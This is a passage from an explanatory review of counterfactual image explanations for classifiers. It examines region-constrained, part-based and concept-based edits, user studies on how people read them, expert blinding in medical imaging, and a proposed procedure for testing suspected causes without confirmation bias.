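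Participants also described the missing features, and their descriptions almost always matched what the edits had added. This shows that they could see what had changed, but not that they had found the cause, since their descriptions would match just as well if the classifier had responded to something else inside the region. The study also had no comparison group that saw unconstrained edits or no edits, so it can't show that limiting edits to one region helped.

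Neither study tested confirmation bias. The researchers didn't ask what participants believed beforehand or give them different beliefs, and they didn't know for certain what the classifier relied on. The second study could have encouraged the bias, because participants saw example pictures before any edit and could form an opinion about how the two classes differ. A person who had noticed that one class was usually striped would have been ready to see stripes as the answer. The paper's claim that region constraints mitigate confirmation bias is therefore based on reasoning about the pictures and hasn't yet been tested with readers.

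### Lemons turned into oranges

Readers can easily conclude more from an intuitive edit than it proves. In one example, a photograph contains lemons among other fruit, and the classifier correctly labels it "lemon". An unconstrained edit towards "orange" makes small changes to all the objects. When the edit is limited to the lemons, the program makes them more orange and the classifier's label changes to "orange".

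In the preprint, Sobieski and colleagues wrote that this allows for "increasing trust in the model", since making lemons more orange correctly changes its decision. The conference version drops that claim and states only that the classifier guides the program to change the image "in a way that is consistent with human intuition". It also adds a discussion of limitations, with a warning that constrained edits may make people overconfident.

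Suppose the classifier ignores colour and responds only to the texture of the peel. The inpainting network has learned from real photographs, in which orange peel usually has the colour of an orange, so it would probably paint both to produce the texture the classifier needs. The reader would see the lemons turn orange and the classifier's answer change to "orange", just as if colour had been the reason.

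Most people already believe that colour distinguishes an orange from a lemon, so they have little reason to look for another explanation. Even if the classifier does use colour, it may not be trustworthy. One that relied on colour alone would misclassify a green, unripe orange.

### Interactions between objects and the missing right answer

Sobieski and colleagues note in the paper's discussion that these explanations also don't show how interactions between objects affect the decision. In another of their examples, the classifier labels a photograph of a volcano and a seashore as "volcano". Editing only the shore, so that the water is a lighter blue and shapes like stones appear, changes the label to "seashore".

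The researchers conclude that this edit helps one understand what the classifier identifies as a seashore. The edit shows that the new shore was enough with the volcano still in view. But it doesn't show whether the original shore would have been enough without the volcano, or whether the lighter water works only beneath a dark mountain. To find out, somebody would have to edit the volcano alone, then both objects, and compare the results.

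The other limit is that nobody knows the right answer for real photographs. Sobieski and colleagues write that the classifier's actual reasoning remains difficult to verify even when an edit looks intuitive. Verification would be easier with invented animals. With Peeky and Stretchy, a region drawn around the animal would have kept the background exactly the same, so the twelve people who noticed a background shift and blamed it would not have seen one. But the region would not have helped anyone separate the effect of the animal's colour from that of the shape of its blocks.

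## Do edits to named parts or concepts work better?

Edits to named parts or concepts are easier to read, and some can separate properties that share the same pixels, which a region constraint can't do. These methods divide an edit by meaning, into parts such as a beak, attributes such as glasses, or objects such as a parked car. None guarantees that the classifier divides the image in the same way.

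### Swapping parts between two birds

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) take photographs of two bird species and look for parts of the second that would change a classifier's decision about the first. They do this without a generative model, by splitting the classifier in two. The first half turns an image into a 7 × 7 grid of cells, each holding 512 numbers that describe that part of the image. The second half turns the grid into class scores. The program copies one cell from the second bird's grid into the first bird's, computes the new scores and puts the old cell back. It tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of cells, keeps the swap that raises the target class's score most, and repeats this until the decision flips. For species with similar attributes, that took 5.3 swaps on average.

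Swapping only the jay's beak cell, like a region constraint, would rule out the branch and the caption but wouldn't separate the beak's colour from its shape. The method can't invent a feature, because every cell comes from a real photograph. But each cell depends on the pixels around it, so a "beak" cell may carry information about the face or the background. The swap takes place inside the network, so the picture of a bird with a pasted beak is only an illustration and doesn't show readers what the classifier received.

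Some of the swaps look absurd. In one, a bird's long legs replaced another bird's head. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, discourage this with a second network, trained without labels, which estimates whether two cells show the same body part. Their program picks the swap with the highest value of

log g + 0.4 · log s

where g is the classifier's probability for the target class after the swap and s is the estimate that the parts match. Suppose that swapping a wing for a head gives g = 0.6 and s = 0.05, while swapping a wing for a wing gives g = 0.3 and s = 0.5. The totals are −1.71 and −1.48, so the program picks the matching wings, although the classifier responded more strongly to the mismatch.

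The full method, which can also draw on several photographs of the target species, raised the share of swaps between matching parts from 8.3% to 35.3%. This measure is strict, since both cells must lie near the same labelled point on the bird. However, when Vandenhende and colleagues added the matching rule without the extra photographs, the average number of swaps needed for a flip rose from 5.5 to 6.8. With the extra photographs, the full method needed 3.9.

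### Learning birds is not learning the classifier

Both groups tested whether their explanations help people tell bird species apart. Goyal and colleagues recruited 26 machine learning graduate students. In each session, a student practised on nine photographs of two species and then classified five more from memory. After a wrong answer during practice, some students saw the regions that the method had picked in the two birds, some saw a heatmap of what mattered for the classifier's prediction, and some learned only that they were wrong. Average test scores were 78.77% with the picked regions, 74.29% with heatmaps and 71.09% with no explanation. The advantage of the picked regions over no explanation reached only 87% confidence, short of the usual 95%. Their advantage over heatmaps reached 51%, so chance could easily account for it.

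Vandenhende and colleagues hired 25 online workers and used 155 pairs of species, with the names hidden. Workers studied ten pairs of photographs in which everything except the chosen regions was blurred, then classified ten new birds. With randomly chosen photographs, they scored 80.5% after seeing matched parts and 76.7% after seeing the swaps from the older method. On a second set of photographs, the scores were 82.1% and 64.3%, but the researchers had deliberately exaggerated the difference by picking photographs on which their own method matched parts better. The second result supports the claim that mismatched parts confuse people, but doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

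A student can do well on these tests without knowing anything about the classifier. Someone who learns from an explanation that cormorants and auklets have different beaks will classify the birds correctly, whether the classifier relies on beaks, on the water behind the birds or on both. If a classifier relied entirely on captions, an accurate explanation would point to the captions and teach students nothing about birds. Students would score better with a misleading explanation that pointed to the beaks. People also score better on these tests if they assume that the classifier's pattern holds in the world. That assumption is harmless when experts have confirmed that beaks distinguish the species, but people make the same inference when they go from a cough to cough drops.

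Vandenhende and colleagues also tried to separate properties within a part by naming the attribute that contributed most to the change. In one example, a swapped wing differs in both colour and pattern, and the explanation names the pattern. They checked the names by counting how often the attribute really belongs to one species and not the other (74.5% of the time), so this test, too, measures knowledge of birds.

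### A separate control for each attribute

Another way to divide an edit is to use a generative model, since some have internal numbers that each control roughly one visible attribute. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduces StylEx, which trains such a model together with the classifier it is meant to explain. The model learns to rebuild photographs so that the classifier gives each copy nearly the same output as the original. A search then raises and lowers each number on many images and measures how much the classifier's score changes. It keeps the number with the largest average effect, sets aside the images that this number explains, and looks for the next one.

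Training the generator with the classifier made a large difference for some images. On photographs of retinas, changing up to ten controls flipped every decision. The same search with an ordinary generator flipped none, because that generator drew only healthy retinas and so its edits couldn't reveal signs of disease.

StylEx can show each attribute alone and then several together. In one example, three changes to a diseased leaf each had a small effect on the score, and together they flipped the decision to "healthy". Some readers of the chronic disease explanations credited a single change with a combined effect, but a reader who sees all four leaf pictures is unlikely to make that mistake. The method works less well when two classes differ in many ways. For cats and dogs, changing ten controls flipped only 25% of decisions, and it took 40 to flip 94%.

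The researchers tested the controls on people in two ways. In the first test, participants watched two animations of one control and then picked which of two other animations showed the same control. They were right between 91.6% and 98.3% of the time, depending on the kind of image, where guessing would give 50%. In the second test, other participants used one to four words to describe the most prominent change they saw. For the control with the most influence on a classifier of perceived age, all of them used the word "glasses".

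These results show that people recognise the changes and agree on what to call them, but not that each control changes only one thing. If the glasses control also deepened the wrinkles a little, everybody would still have written "glasses", since the question asked for only one change. The first test would be just as easy, because a control that always adds glasses and wrinkles is as recognisable as one that adds glasses alone.

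### Why glasses can bring wrinkles with them

A direction that seems to represent one attribute can also include others that occur with it in the training data. For example, a simpler technique finds the direction for "glasses" by subtracting the average encoding of faces without glasses from the average encoding of faces with them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe an equivalent calculation and warn that the result can mix correlated features.

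Suppose an encoding has two numbers, one for glasses (0 or 1) and one for wrinkles. The wrinkle value averages 0.6 for faces with glasses and 0.3 for faces without them. The direction for glasses is then (1, 0.3). Adding it to a face without glasses adds glasses and raises the wrinkle value by 0.3. If the classifier's age score is ten times the wrinkle value and ignores glasses, the score rises by 3. The reader sees new glasses and an older predicted age, and wrongly concludes that the classifier uses glasses to predict age.

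Delzer and Bender recommend computing the direction from images of a single class, for example only from faces labelled "old". This removes the mixing that comes from the difference between the classes. It doesn't help with attributes that also occur together within a class, such as glasses and grey hair among older people.

StylEx learns its controls rather than computing them from labels, but it could have the same problem. It selects the controls that move the classifier's score most, so it could favour a control that adds both glasses and wrinkles over one that adds glasses alone, because the mixed control may well move an age score more.

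*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) explicitly trains the generator to make each control produce a distinct change. An extra network compares a picture before and after an edit and predicts which control made the change. The generator is penalised whenever the prediction is wrong. In one test, a classifier accepted an image if the object in it was red or the floor was cyan. An earlier method, adapted to produce two explanations, found the same colour change twice, while DISSECT found both the red object and the cyan floor.

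DISSECT also found clues that the researchers had planted. They drew artificial skin lesions in which surgical markings appeared more often beside melanomas, and DISSECT produced separate edits for jagged borders, uneven colour and the markings. They also trained a smile classifier on portraits in which everyone who smiled had either blond hair or a fringe. One control mainly turned hair blond, and the other pushed the image towards having a fringe. A reader who saw only the first control would probably have missed the link between fringes and smiling.

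However, the penalty makes the controls different from one another, not necessarily simple. If one control changed a lesion's colour and border, and another changed its size and added markings, the extra network could still tell them apart perfectly. Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't guarantee that every control has a clear meaning or that the method finds every bias. They suggest studies with people as a next step, so DISSECT's results show what the edits contain but not what readers conclude from them.

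### Asking for a second, different counterfactual

Bender and colleagues start from three requirements for explanations that Swartout and Moore set out in 1993. Fidelity means the explanation describes what the classifier actually does. Understandability means the reader can follow the explanation, which Bender and colleagues interpret as changing few features. Sufficiency means the explanation gives enough information to act on, which they interpret as offering several different counterfactuals for one image.

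Their program, SCE, follows the gradient of the smoothed copy of the classifier. At every step, it restores the original pixels wherever the edit has changed them only slightly, and it stops when the real classifier's decision flips. It then locks the changes it has made and searches again, so that the next counterfactual has to change something else. For a classifier of blond hair, the first edit might darken the hair and the second might add a beard. The second edit would show that the classifier also responds to whether the person looks male.

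With the jay, a lock could automatically produce a picture that flips the classification with the original feathers in place, which would refute a reader's belief that new feathers are necessary. A failed search is much harder to interpret. In the invented jay example, suppose the first edit changes the feathers and the branch, worth 2 points each, and the program then locks both. Only the head is left, which adds 1 point, so the search fails. A reader might conclude that the feathers and the branch are both needed, but changing either of them together with the head would have been enough.

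Bender and colleagues compared SCE with earlier methods on the portraits where they had added a copyright tag correlated with smiling. To test fidelity, they trained another network to imitate the classifier and checked whether edits that flipped the classifier's prediction also flipped the imitator's. An edit that works on only one of two similar networks probably exploits a quirk of that network. All of SCE's edits flipped both, compared with 55.9% for ACE and 12.4% for DiME.

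They also measured whether the explanations helped repair the classifier. A simulated user who knew the right answers used the edits to correct the training data, and the researchers retrained the classifier. Retraining removed 69.6% of the classifier's errors with SCE's edits and 37.8% with ACE's. The second counterfactual may have contributed little to such gains. On a simpler dataset with one spurious feature, SCE removed 93.4% of errors with the lock and 89.9% without it. A classifier with several spurious features would be a better test.

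One reason Bender and colleagues give for using the simulated user is that people might prefer explanations they "merely" expect. That is a good reason not to score explanations by human approval. But the simulated user has no expectations, so these results can't show whether real readers would give up theirs after seeing a second picture.

### An easier question for the reader

Delzer and Bender tested several ways to stop classifiers from relying on spurious features. In one of them, counterfactual knowledge distillation, a person judges counterfactuals. The person has to decide which class the edited picture really belongs to, rather than why the classifier changed its decision.

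Suppose a classifier of smiles has learned to rely on a watermark. An edit makes the watermark bolder without changing the mouth, and the classifier's output changes to "smiling". A person can see that nobody in the picture is smiling. The program labels the picture "not smiling", adds it to the training data and trains the classifier again. Delzer and Bender call such an edit a "false" counterfactual because it doesn't change the feature that defines the class, even though it accurately explains the classifier.

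This question leaves little room for confirmation bias, since the person never has to choose between possible causes. If the edit had changed both the watermark and the earrings, the correct label would still be "not smiling", and the classifier would learn to rely less on both. But the method can miss a flaw when an edit changes the defining feature along with another one. One of the study's datasets has microscope images of ovarian follicles. Growing follicles have more layers of cells and are usually larger, but only the layers define them. If an edit added layers and also enlarged the follicle, it would count as "true" and the method would discard it, even if the classifier had responded only to the size. This should happen less often with SCE, which makes the edits, than with other tools, because SCE tries to change one feature at a time.

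Delzer and Bender made the task hard by using only 1,000 images for four of their five datasets, with just eight training examples for each of the rarest combinations of class and spurious feature. Counterfactual knowledge distillation improved the classifiers more consistently than the four other methods they tested. Bender helped develop this method, so a test by an independent group would be useful. A program that knows the right answers can replace the human judge in such experiments, so their success doesn't show how reliably people would sort the pictures.

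### Removing one object at a time

V-CECE edits whole objects. Spanos and colleagues tested it mainly on photographs taken from cars, which a classifier sorts into "stop" and "move". Each photograph comes with a list of the objects in it. To explain a "stop", the program finds the "move" photograph with the most similar list, then uses a standard matching algorithm to find the edits that turn one list into the other with the smallest total change. Replacing an object counts as a larger change the further apart the two words are in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy by meaning. Adding or removing an object counts as a change equal to its distance from the top of the hierarchy.

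The program can order these edits in three ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can read images, can choose the next edit based on the picture. The program can also start with the edits that matter most across the whole dataset, or use that measure to rank only the edits planned for this picture. For each edit, one network finds the object, another outlines it, and Stable Diffusion repaints the outlined area and a small margin. Claude also chooses what should appear behind a removed object. The program then runs the classifier on the new picture and stops if the decision has flipped.

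Readers can name each edit and see which ones were not enough to flip the decision. Stopping early also keeps many unneeded items out of the explanation. On a set of everyday scenes, decisions flipped after two or three edits, while earlier methods that only listed the differences between two images named about 12.

Carrying out the whole list guarantees only that the picture has the same listed objects as some "move" photograph. It doesn't guarantee a change of class, although Spanos and colleagues write that it does. With DenseNet, an older type of image network, completing the list failed to flip the decision for between 11% and 15% of the lists. Either DenseNet was responding to something not on the lists, or the repainting had gone wrong.

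### When did people expect the decision to flip?

Spanos and colleagues showed 31 people the original photographs and the numbered steps of each edit. The participants marked the step at which "stop" should have become "move" and judged whether the picture had severe visual flaws.

| Classifier | Edits until people expected a flip | Edits until the classifier flipped | Visually correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
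| DenseNet | 2.21 | 5.22 | 59.71% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.27 | 7.35 | 34.24% |
| EfficientNet | 2.66 | 5.96 | 30.17% |
| Swin | 2.25 | 6.31 | 56.66% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.88 | 2.91 | 69.58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.33 | 2.19 | 81.20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.37 | 2.50 | 79.98% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning first | 2.69 | 4.33 | 70.01% |

At one point the paper's text gives 59.7% as the share of DenseNet's images with flaws, but the table and the appendix both give 59.7% as the share without flaws.

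In one example, the first edit removes a car that blocks the road. People said that the driver could now move, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer, but DenseNet's output was still "stop". Its classification changed only after six edits, when the pavement and a building were also gone and a halo had appeared. Somebody who saw only the first and last pictures would naturally attribute the change to the missing car, although removing the car alone had not changed DenseNet's output.

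Spanos and colleagues conclude that the Claude models understand these scenes much as people do and that the older networks don't. The example supports this, but the averages are weaker evidence than they appear. Each series of pictures normally ended when the classifier's decision flipped, so participants could rarely mark a later step than the classifier's. People who picked steps at random would have averaged 3.11 for DenseNet and 1.60 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The real answers came earlier than that, by 0.90 of a step for DenseNet and 0.27 for Claude. A difference remains, but much of the original gap comes from the study's design.

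The two kinds of model don't differ consistently either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed 2.50 edits when it answered at once and 4.33 when it reasoned first. Spanos and colleagues also scored how consistently each object mattered to a classifier, and the highest score for Claude 3 Haiku was 0.23, the same as for DenseNet. In the larger automatic test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed more edits when it chose the order (3.10) than when the program used either of the other orderings (2.65 and 2.44), so it doesn't seem to benefit from choosing edits itself.

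Spanos and colleagues acknowledge that they had few participants and haven't measured how much individual people agreed. Newer models have since replaced every version of Claude in the study, so its figures for those models are weak evidence about current ones.

### Readable edits and faithful edits

All these methods make an edit easier to read by restricting what it may contain, but any restriction can exclude what the classifier uses, just as a region drawn around the jay leaves out the caption. Naming the edit can also mislead readers, because an edit may be called "feathers" when the classifier responded only to a faint pattern that came with the repainted feathers.

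Vandenhende and colleagues call their explanations faithful because the matching rule affects only which swaps the program chooses, and the classifier's output still determines when the class has changed. The class changes are real, but the rule also hides some swaps that affect the output more. Even a silly-looking swap can be informative. If replacing a wing with a head has a strong effect, the classifier may depend little on where on the bird a pattern appears.

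Spanos and colleagues argue that assuming human concepts can be worse than showing an unintelligible adversarial edit. This seems right when someone is looking for faults in a classifier, because "the car was removed" sounds like the reason its output changed, even if a halo in the edited image caused the change. Readers are unlikely to mistake a scatter of altered pixels for a reason.

Restricting edits to named concepts does little harm if the classifier uses those concepts, and failed edits give some indication of whether it does. If the decision stays the same after every object on the list has been changed, a reader has good reason to look beyond objects. A successful edit is less informative, since Sobieski and colleagues could flip most decisions by editing almost any region. The risk of confirmation bias is probably greatest after a successful edit, because a reader who already suspected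 that the classifier relied on the car now has a picture and a word that support his suspicion. None of these studies measured what readers believed before they saw the edits, so it is unknown whether names make people more likely to settle on the cause they expected.

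## Can presentation and checking prevent wrong conclusions?

Better presentation can prevent some wrong conclusions, mostly by giving readers information they lacked. In the largest experiment, people understood a loan program much better when its counterfactuals stated ranges of values. In a smaller one, giving people more control over the counterfactuals made the task more frustrating and didn't improve their understanding. Neither experiment tested confirmation bias, and both used tables of features instead of images.

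### Ranges instead of single values

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of counterfactual for rejected loan applications. A point-based counterfactual gives one value for each feature, such as an income of $854. A region-based counterfactual gives a range, such as an income between $412 and $1,013, and guarantees that the program will approve any application whose values all lie within their ranges. "Region" here refers to these ranges, not to the part of an image that a region constraint allows a program to edit.

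The 252 participants, all living in the United States, each saw one kind of counterfactual, presented as a table of numbers, a sentence or a set of number lines. They then answered 12 questions. Four asked which of three changes would be most likely to get an application approved, and four asked whether the program would approve a new application. The other four asked which feature of an approved application would be most likely to cause a rejection if it changed slightly.

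| Measure | Single values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Predictions made with high confidence (out of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |

All three differences were significant, and the first was very large (partial η² = 0.47). Guessing would probably give a little over four correct answers, so people who saw single values did only slightly better than chance.

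The presentation format (table, sentence or number lines) had no significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly (p = 0.75) or on their self-rated understanding (p = 0.125). It did affect their speed, with people taking about six minutes to answer the questions with number lines and about eight with sentences.

Ranges probably helped because they contain more information. A single value doesn't show how far a feature can move before the decision changes, so people who saw only single values had to guess. Of these 125 people, 45 described judging new applications by how close they were to the stated values. This can fail, because the program may reject an application that is very close to an approved one. Of the 127 people who saw ranges, 59 described simply checking whether the values fell within them.

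A range still doesn't show which changes are necessary. If the ranges require a higher income and a smaller loan, the guarantee covers only applications that meet both conditions. The program might also approve an applicant who met just one of them, so the ranges don't justify concluding that it rejects everything outside them.

People who felt they understood the program tended to answer more questions correctly. However, ranges raised both scores, and VanNostrand and colleagues don't mention analysing the two groups separately, so part of this link may be due to which explanation people saw.

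Some of the counterfactuals were counterintuitive, such as those that called for a larger loan. Sixty-nine participants said they were confused about why the program favored particular values, and a few suspected that it was "predatory" or "sketchy". The researchers had deliberately mixed intuitive and counterintuitive suggestions, told participants not to rely on their assumptions, and paid bonuses for correct answers. The main analysis combines the scores for the two kinds of suggestion, although comparing them would have been a useful test of confirmation bias. The comments suggest that people look for a justification when an explanation surprises them. Someone who already expects feathers to matter won't be surprised by the jay edit, so they have less reason to question it.

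### More control over the counterfactuals

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) asked 64 students in Karlsruhe to work out how a classifier used five features. The features were called only A to E, so general knowledge couldn't help. A, B and C affected the outcome, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it. During a 30-minute session, students could pick any of ten inputs and request sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked.

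The settings that produced the counterfactuals were fixed for one group. For a second group, the program randomly varied how readily each feature could change and sometimes kept a feature from changing at all. The third group controlled these settings with sliders.

| Measure | Fixed settings | Random settings | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, from a test (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
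| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |

The groups did not differ significantly in their test scores or in their satisfaction with the explanations. Students with sliders explored the most but felt they understood the least, significantly less than students with fixed settings. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the fixed group had an illusion of explanatory depth, a tendency to overestimate one's understanding of complex things. With about 21 students per group and high scores in all three, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

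The researchers tried to give every group the same information, so that any difference would come from control alone. They didn't quite succeed, because students with fixed settings never saw a set of counterfactuals made with a chosen feature locked. Such sets are valuable because a student who believes that every flip requires a change in A can lock A and see whether the program still finds counterfactuals. This is the same test as protecting the jay's feathers.

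Students with sliders locked 33% of the features in their requests, compared with 14% when the program chose at random. Kölmel and colleagues think students did this to simplify the task, but the study didn't record students' reasons. If that explanation is right, people who are given a way to refute their beliefs may not use it for that purpose.

### Editing a bird one part at a time

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, let 24 people edit photographs of birds. Each of six menus changed one part of the bird, such as turning a red wing blue, and the screen then showed the prediction and explanation for the edited bird. The researchers had prepared these explanations as mock-ups. Participants also tried static explanations, sliders that hid the less important parts of an explanation, and labels that appeared when they pointed at something.

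In interviews, 20 participants said the editing was useful for understanding the classifier's reasoning in general. Some used it to clear up misunderstandings of a static explanation, but 12 participants found it overwhelming. Six menus with two options each give 64 possible birds, and participants had only about two minutes for each explanation. Eleven struggled to separate causes because the effect of one edit could depend on the others. Participants preferred the labels to the editing (p = 0.02), and their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between formats.

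In 61 of 72 trials, participants edited one part at a time and restored it before trying the next. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend designs that enforce this practice, so that users can see what each edit does. Such a design would hide causes that only work together, as in the invented jay example. A tool could instead start with single edits and then allow pairs.

Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that interactive tools could encourage confirmation bias, because people might keep editing until an explanation matches what they already believe. Their study didn't test this. The risk is similar when users choose which region of an image to paint.

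### Asking readers to consider rival causes

With all these designs, readers can ignore any cause they don't already suspect. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes a decision aid that would make this harder. Most explainable systems recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, presents evidence for and against several hypotheses and leaves the judgement to the user. Miller would still keep recommendations in some settings, since they may work best for decisions made at scale.

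*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes such a tool for images, using skin cancer as its example. It shows users which visual concepts are evidence for and against different diagnoses. It measures the strength of this evidence with weight of evidence, which is normally the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If a similar tool compared causes of the classifier's decision, it would give the original jay edit a weight of 0 for feathers rather than the head as the cause, and readers would see that the picture favours neither.

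Experiments support using this approach to make decisions. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people who saw evidence for and against a hypothesis decided more accurately, and relied less on the system, than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. However, they were slightly more prone than the recommendation group to under-reliance, or making too little use of the system when it was right. Weighing evidence also takes more effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

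The hypotheses in this work concern the decision itself, such as which disease a patient has, but someone reading the jay edit wants to know why the classifier changed its answer. Comparing rival causes may well help with that too, though Le and colleagues' results don't show it.

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, argue that people should change what they use explanations for. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) summarises their distinction between two cultures. "Blue" explanations serve users and address responsibility, law, trust and ethics, while "red" ones help researchers and developers explore models and find their faults. Biecek and Samek consider the red kind neglected.

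This is an argument, not an experimental result. A reader looking for faults should be less willing to accept the first plausible cause, but such readers also have expectations and can take an ambiguous edit as confirmation as easily as anyone else.

A program could also select counterfactuals that are likely to surprise the reader, as Polyjuice (2021) does for text. For a reader who believes the classifier relies on feathers, a good choice would be a picture with the jay's own feathers that the classifier still labels "bulbul". But the program would have to estimate what the reader expects, which varies from reader to reader. Surprising cases may also be rare, so a reader who saw only these could get a distorted idea of how the classifier usually behaves.

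### Dermatologists who didn't know the classifier's answer

Medical researchers often have experts review their counterfactuals, but not always to find out what the classifier uses. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, ophthalmologists and AI researchers judged whether the edited images looked realistic. A realistic edit can still mislead readers about what caused the classifier's decision.

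In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) took more care over how experts read the images. They examined five classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, that help to distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions. For each photograph and classifier, a generative model made one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, independently compared the versions of 192 photographs for all five classifiers, 960 pairs in total.

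The dermatologists didn't know which version in each pair the classifier had called malignant. A program randomised which version appeared on the left and shuffled together pairs from different classifiers. For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. The researchers then turned these descriptions into a list of attributes to speed up the remaining work, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.

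This blinding matters because dermatologists associate dark pigment with melanoma. If they had known the classifier's answers, they might have looked for darker pigment in the malignant version and overlooked it in the benign one. They found that one classifier, ModelDerm, tended to treat darker lesions as benign in photographs taken through a magnifying instrument. Dermatologists would expect the opposite, so their expectations can't have determined everything they reported.

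The blinding was not perfect. The dermatologists could often have guessed which version the classifier rated as more malignant, because they generally agreed with every classifier except ModelDerm. They also had to say which picture looked more like a melanoma before they listed the differences, which could have led them to look for differences that supported their choice. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may hide patterns peculiar to AI, and that how often an expert reports an attribute depends partly on how easy it is to see.

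The researchers then tested one finding, that the dermatologists had often noted pinker background skin in one version than in the other. They changed only the colour of 20,260 photographs and ran the classifiers again. When the photographs were pinker, the classifier DeepDerm made more benign predictions and the classifier Scanoma made more malignant ones, as expected from the dermatologists' notes.

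DeGrave and colleagues say this validates the attributes they identified, but it directly confirms only the effect of colour. They had no reliable way to change most of the other attributes separately. Darker background skin, for instance, could reflect a darker skin tone or poorer lighting, and the counterfactuals couldn't show which one the classifiers responded to.

### A panel with different kinds of expertise

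*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) relied on discussion among experts. The researchers used StylEx to vary one attribute at a time in eye photographs and chest X-rays, then showed the results to a panel of clinicians, social scientists and machine learning engineers. Six of the article's authors took part, including two who had developed the models. The article describes no blinding.

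The panel's variety helped prevent false conclusions about the world. One classifier was more likely to predict low haemoglobin when a person wore thicker eyeliner. The panel suggested that the eyeliner reflected the person's sex and age, since low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. The researchers could partly check this because they had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner went with a higher predicted chance that the person was female. A specific alternative explanation like this gives readers more information than a general warning that correlation is not causation, such as the one Tešić and Hahn tested.

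Experts can also explain almost any result after seeing it. According to the article's results section, overexposed chest X-rays were more likely to count as abnormal, but according to its summary, underexposed ones were. The panel attributed the result to hospitals often X-raying sicker patients with portable machines, whose exposure varies more. That explanation fits either result, so neither is much evidence for it. If the panel had written down which direction it expected before seeing the result, the result could have counted against the explanation.

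Lang and colleagues treat such explanations as hypotheses. They compared some attributes with published research and left others for later studies. Agreement with that research is reassuring, but it isn't an independent test if the panel already knew the research when it interpreted the pictures.

### A checking procedure for the jay

A reader with access to the classifier and an editing tool could combine these precautions with tests that distinguish between the candidate causes. The procedure below is a synthesis that has not been validated.

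The reader begins by writing down the expected cause and what would count against it. For the jay, this could be "The new feathers determine the answer, so pictures with them will get 'bulbul' and pictures without them will get 'jay'." A vaguer belief, such as "feathers matter", is too easy to reconcile with any result.

The next task is to list every visible change. This is best done by a second person who knows neither the classifier's answers nor what the reader expects, as with DeGrave and colleagues' dermatologists. A map of the differences between the two photographs can reveal changes that people overlook. The list might contain the feathers, the head, the branch and the caption.

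The reader then undoes each change in turn, predicting the classifier's answer before running it. In the invented example, the feathers and the branch are worth 2 points each, the head 1 and the caption 0. The classifier needs 3 points to answer "bulbul".

| Change undone | Reader's prediction | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feathers | jay | bulbul |
| Head | bulbul | bulbul |
| Branch | bulbul | bulbul |
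| Caption | bulbul | bulbul |

Three of the four predictions are correct, but the first picture shows that the belief is false. Without a written prediction, a reader could easily give more weight to the three successes. Predictions based on this false belief are correct for 12 of the 16 possible combinations of changes, so a reader who tried a few pictures at random would mostly see correct predictions.

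The reader might then adopt a weaker belief, that new feathers are enough but not necessary. This is also wrong, because a picture in which only the feathers are changed scores 2 and the classifier answers "jay". The feathers do matter, but the reader has to test the changes in pairs to find that out.

Testing every pair becomes impractical as the list grows. A shorter version uses two pictures for each suspected cause, one that changes only that cause and one that changes everything else. This would have refuted both beliefs about the feathers, though it can't reveal which changes work together. The reader should test causes that seem absurd, such as the caption, the same way as the one they favour. Repainting the jay's feathers as jay feathers is also worthwhile, to check that the editing tool itself doesn't change the answer.

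Finally, the reader repeats the tests on new photographs, chosen before seeing any results. Suppose new feathers and a new head together flip the decision in all 20 photographs. The combination could still fail for about 14% of jays, because a rule that fails that often has about a 5% chance of passing 20 random tests. The other combinations need repeating too, because 20 flips from the same edit can't separate the effect of the feathers from that of the head. Running all 14 partial combinations on 20 photographs takes 280 edited pictures, and the shorter version takes 160 if the reader suspects all four changes. If a rule fails on some photographs, the reader should report how many and not replace them with others where it works.
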